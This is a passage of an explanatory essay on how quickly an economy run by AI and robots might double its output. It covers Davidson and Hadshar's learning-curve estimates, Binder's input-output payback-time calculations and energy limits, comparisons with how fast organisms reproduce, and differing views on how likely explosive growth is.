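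They also check whether the Earth would fill up before doubling became very fast. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet powered humanoid robots, each using 100 watts like a human body, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 10⁵, which leaves room for 30 doublings. If every three doublings halved the cost, and the doubling time with it, the doubling time would fall about a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. If each halving took five doublings, it would fall to a few days.

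This check counts doublings of humanoid robots, the scarcest part of the system. Robots have 30 doublings ahead of them, but power stations and steelworks are already common. Those 10¹⁴ robots would use about 550 times as much power as the world does now, which is only nine doublings. If the learning curve has to apply to industry as a whole, and industry doesn't become much more energy-efficient, the doubling time falls to about six weeks in the middle case and three and a half months in the slow one. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

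The assumed learning curve may also be too steep. The figure of three doublings for the whole economy comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured how technology responds to research, not to production. Doubling the number of robots doesn't automatically double research. In the wartime data described earlier, about half of the fall in cost was associated with the passage of time, and little time passes in a six-week doubling. If that half disappeared, cost would halve after six doublings instead of three.

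### A steelworks and a workshop

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, leaves out learning in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work but production methods never improved. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings.

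To illustrate the method, suppose a much smaller economy has one kind of machine, which can make either four tonnes of steel or two more machines a year. Each new machine takes six tonnes of steel to build. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything.

Binder defines a sector's payback time as the time its equipment needs to produce enough of its own output to replace itself, counting what other sectors use along the way. A machine in the steelworks takes a year and a half to make the steel in another machine. A machine in the workshop takes half a year to build another machine, provided that it has the steel. Every new machine needs both kinds of work, so it costs two years of machine time, and the growth rate is

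1 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 a year

The economy doubles every 1.4 years, which is the fastest growth any arrangement of its machines can sustain. This maximum is called the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for any number of sectors.

To reach it, the economy has to keep three-quarters of its machines in the steelworks. Out of 100 machines, 75 make 300 tonnes of steel a year, and the 25 in the workshop turn it into 50 new machines. If the economy starts with 50 machines in the steelworks and 50 in the workshop, it makes only enough steel for 33 new machines, and two-thirds of the workshop's capacity is idle.

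The longest payback time also limits how fast the whole economy can grow. Even if the workshop were infinitely fast, growth would rise only to 0.67 a year, because making each machine's steel would still take a year and a half.

### Doubling about once a year

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), applies this method to the American tables, with allowances for equipment that wears out. He adds one complication at a time, and the doubling time in months lengthens as follows:

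| After including | Round-the-clock work, with normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 26 | 15 |

An automated economy would probably fall between the two columns, so Binder's main estimate is that physical output would double roughly every year. The last row uses one standard model of saving, but a country in an arms race might reinvest far more. Tables for 15 other rich countries, leaving out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data, give similar doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years when labour is free and plants keep their present hours.

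Growth is so much faster than today's because adding equipment no longer depends on finding more human workers. In the oven example from the section on investment, the second oven comes with a second baker, which is the condition for the AK model. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out, so little is left to expand production.

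The estimate depends on robots and computing being cheap. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and that matching a human brain takes about the amount of computing given by a well-known central estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. In his own series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at the hours plants work today. Doubling would still be about ten times as fast as in an economy growing 3% a year, but the slowdown is significant, although Binder writes in his essay that it wouldn't be. Replying to comments as djbinder, he agreed that AI needing a thousand times more computing could hold growth back strongly, though he didn't expect this to last.

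Today's economy resembles the small economy with too many machines in the workshop. It produces mostly consumer goods and services, and machinery accounts for about 1% of output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to that mix. With realistic construction delays, the output of power stations and other utilities takes about four years to double for the first time and a little over two more to double again. Yearly doubling would therefore begin several years after full automation.

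Once it began, this growth would be exponential, and even a fixed doubling time of one day would not produce a finite-time singularity. In Davidson and Hadshar's version, growth is hyperbolic only while learning keeps shortening the doubling time. If the robots' doubling time stopped falling at six weeks, their growth would become exponential too.

Either version would soon run into limits. At one doubling a year, energy use would take nine years to reach the level that Davidson and Hadshar's 10¹⁴ robots require.

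### Energy as the bottleneck

Binder finds that energy limits growth more than anything else. In an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the power sector has a payback time of 1.6 years, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The next longest, for machine tools, is 29 days. The whole economy doubles about every 17 months. With fossil fuels it could double in about seven, but cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. (Both figures assume that the economy has stopped maintaining things that only human workers need. The table above doesn't assume this, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

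Better solar power could loosen this limit. Today's panels take about a year to produce the energy that went into making them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, nearly all equipment is new, so long life is mostly wasted. Binder designs a panel that lasts a year, made of thin plastic film that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to make the panel, its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The thermodynamic minimum for the same design is about three days.

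The factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and faster growth makes this matter more. If capital grows at a rate g per day, its average age is 1/g days, so each factory has had less time to repay what went into it. For this design, the full payback time in days comes to about

10.4 + 154g

Since the growth rate g can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth satisfies 154g² + 10.4g = 1. That gives g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days, and Binder's other designs give between 9 and 23 days.

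These numbers depend on equipment that nobody has built. The solar cells use layered perovskites, crystals that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale in this form. Researchers have shown the battery's catalyst working for hundreds of hours, but not for a year. Binder used an AI model to estimate the lightest possible plant for each production step. This version of the cells also needs caesium, and known reserves would run out once the cells supplied roughly five times the world's present power use, though he thinks other designs could avoid it.

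Even if every number is right, the calculation shows only that energy wouldn't prevent doubling in weeks. Binder points out that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than panels and might be harder to speed up. Eliminating energy costs in the present economy would raise its maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

### What a rat needs

Living things show that a complicated object can copy itself quickly. Some typical fast doubling times, in good conditions, are:

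| Organism | Approximate weight | Doubling time | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | a trillionth of a gram | 20 minutes | broth rich in ready-made nutrients |
| Fastest single-celled algae | well under a millionth of a gram | a couple of hours | light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Duckweed | a milligram | about two days | the same |
| Fruit fly | a milligram | days | yeast and rotting fruit |
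| Rat | 300 grams | six weeks | grain and other food |
| Elephant | several tonnes | ten years | plants |

The six-week doubling time for rats, like the half-year for the machines in the workshop, depends on someone else supplying the materials. Rats eat protein and starch that plants have already made. A colony that had to grow its own grain would need more land and another harvest for each doubling, and most grain takes months to ripen. Robots would have to start with ore, so the six-week figure leaves out much of the work that Binder's tables include.

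Algae and duckweed are fairer comparisons because they make their own food from sunlight. But they need nitrogen and phosphorus in a form they can absorb, and they produce little except more algae and duckweed. Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances. An industrial economy has to make all the machines that make its steel, cables and chips. Fruit flies and rats have brains, but they don't make such machines either.

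Larger organisms also double more slowly, but size is a poor guide to how fast people or robots can build things. Bacteria are quick partly because they are small, while an elephant carries each calf for 22 months and then waits years for it to mature. A car factory is far heavier than an elephant, so the same trend would suggest that copying one takes decades, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Builders can put up the walls while other firms make the machinery, whereas an elephant has to grow from a single cell. Because size is a poor guide, the speed of bacteria is also weaker evidence that tiny machines would be fast.

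Machines have other advantages over animals. A new robot can start with a copy of everything the old robots have learned, while a young rat has to grow up first. Factories can also use steel machinery and long-distance power lines, which no animal can grow. For reasons like these, an introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy itself.

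Organisms show that complex things don't have to take years to copy themselves. In the argument from rats to robots, they also serve as a guide to the speed that industry will eventually reach, but payback times are better evidence of that because they cover the mines and power stations as well as the robots.

### Possible growth and likely growth

Binder's method gives the fastest growth that a set of techniques allows. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation assumes AI that can do all the necessary work, robots that can carry it out, and owners who reinvest most of what they earn, and input-output tables contain no evidence about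 any of these.

Binder does argue for them separately. He reasons that AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot, since people have long done skilled work through remote-controlled arms. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would leave a little over four years to automate the last task. The argument requires that people can switch jobs quickly and that the last task isn't one that only a few specialists can do.

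He also thinks regulation could delay an explosion more easily than prevent it. If two countries began level and automated factories doubled their production every year, a country that allowed the factories two years before its rival would have four times the production. Even if it reinvested only half its output, its production would still double every 20 months. This gives governments a strong reason to allow the factories, though they might still agree to hold back if they feared what the factories would build.

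There is little direct evidence so far of how fast automated factories could copy themselves. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists objections to explosive growth, including that no part of the economy has shown any sign of it. Davidson and Hadshar reply, in effect, that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times. But those industries drew workers, materials and money from a much larger, slow-growing economy. None of them made its own inputs, so their growth shows how quickly factories can expand when the rest of the economy supplies them.

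People who start from the same premise still give very different odds of explosive growth. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate that predates these estimates, defined it as growth at ten or more times the past century's average rate for at least a decade. One debater gave it a 65% chance once AI had automated the vast majority of human tasks. The other expected growth to speed up, but put the chance of an explosion at 10% to 20%.
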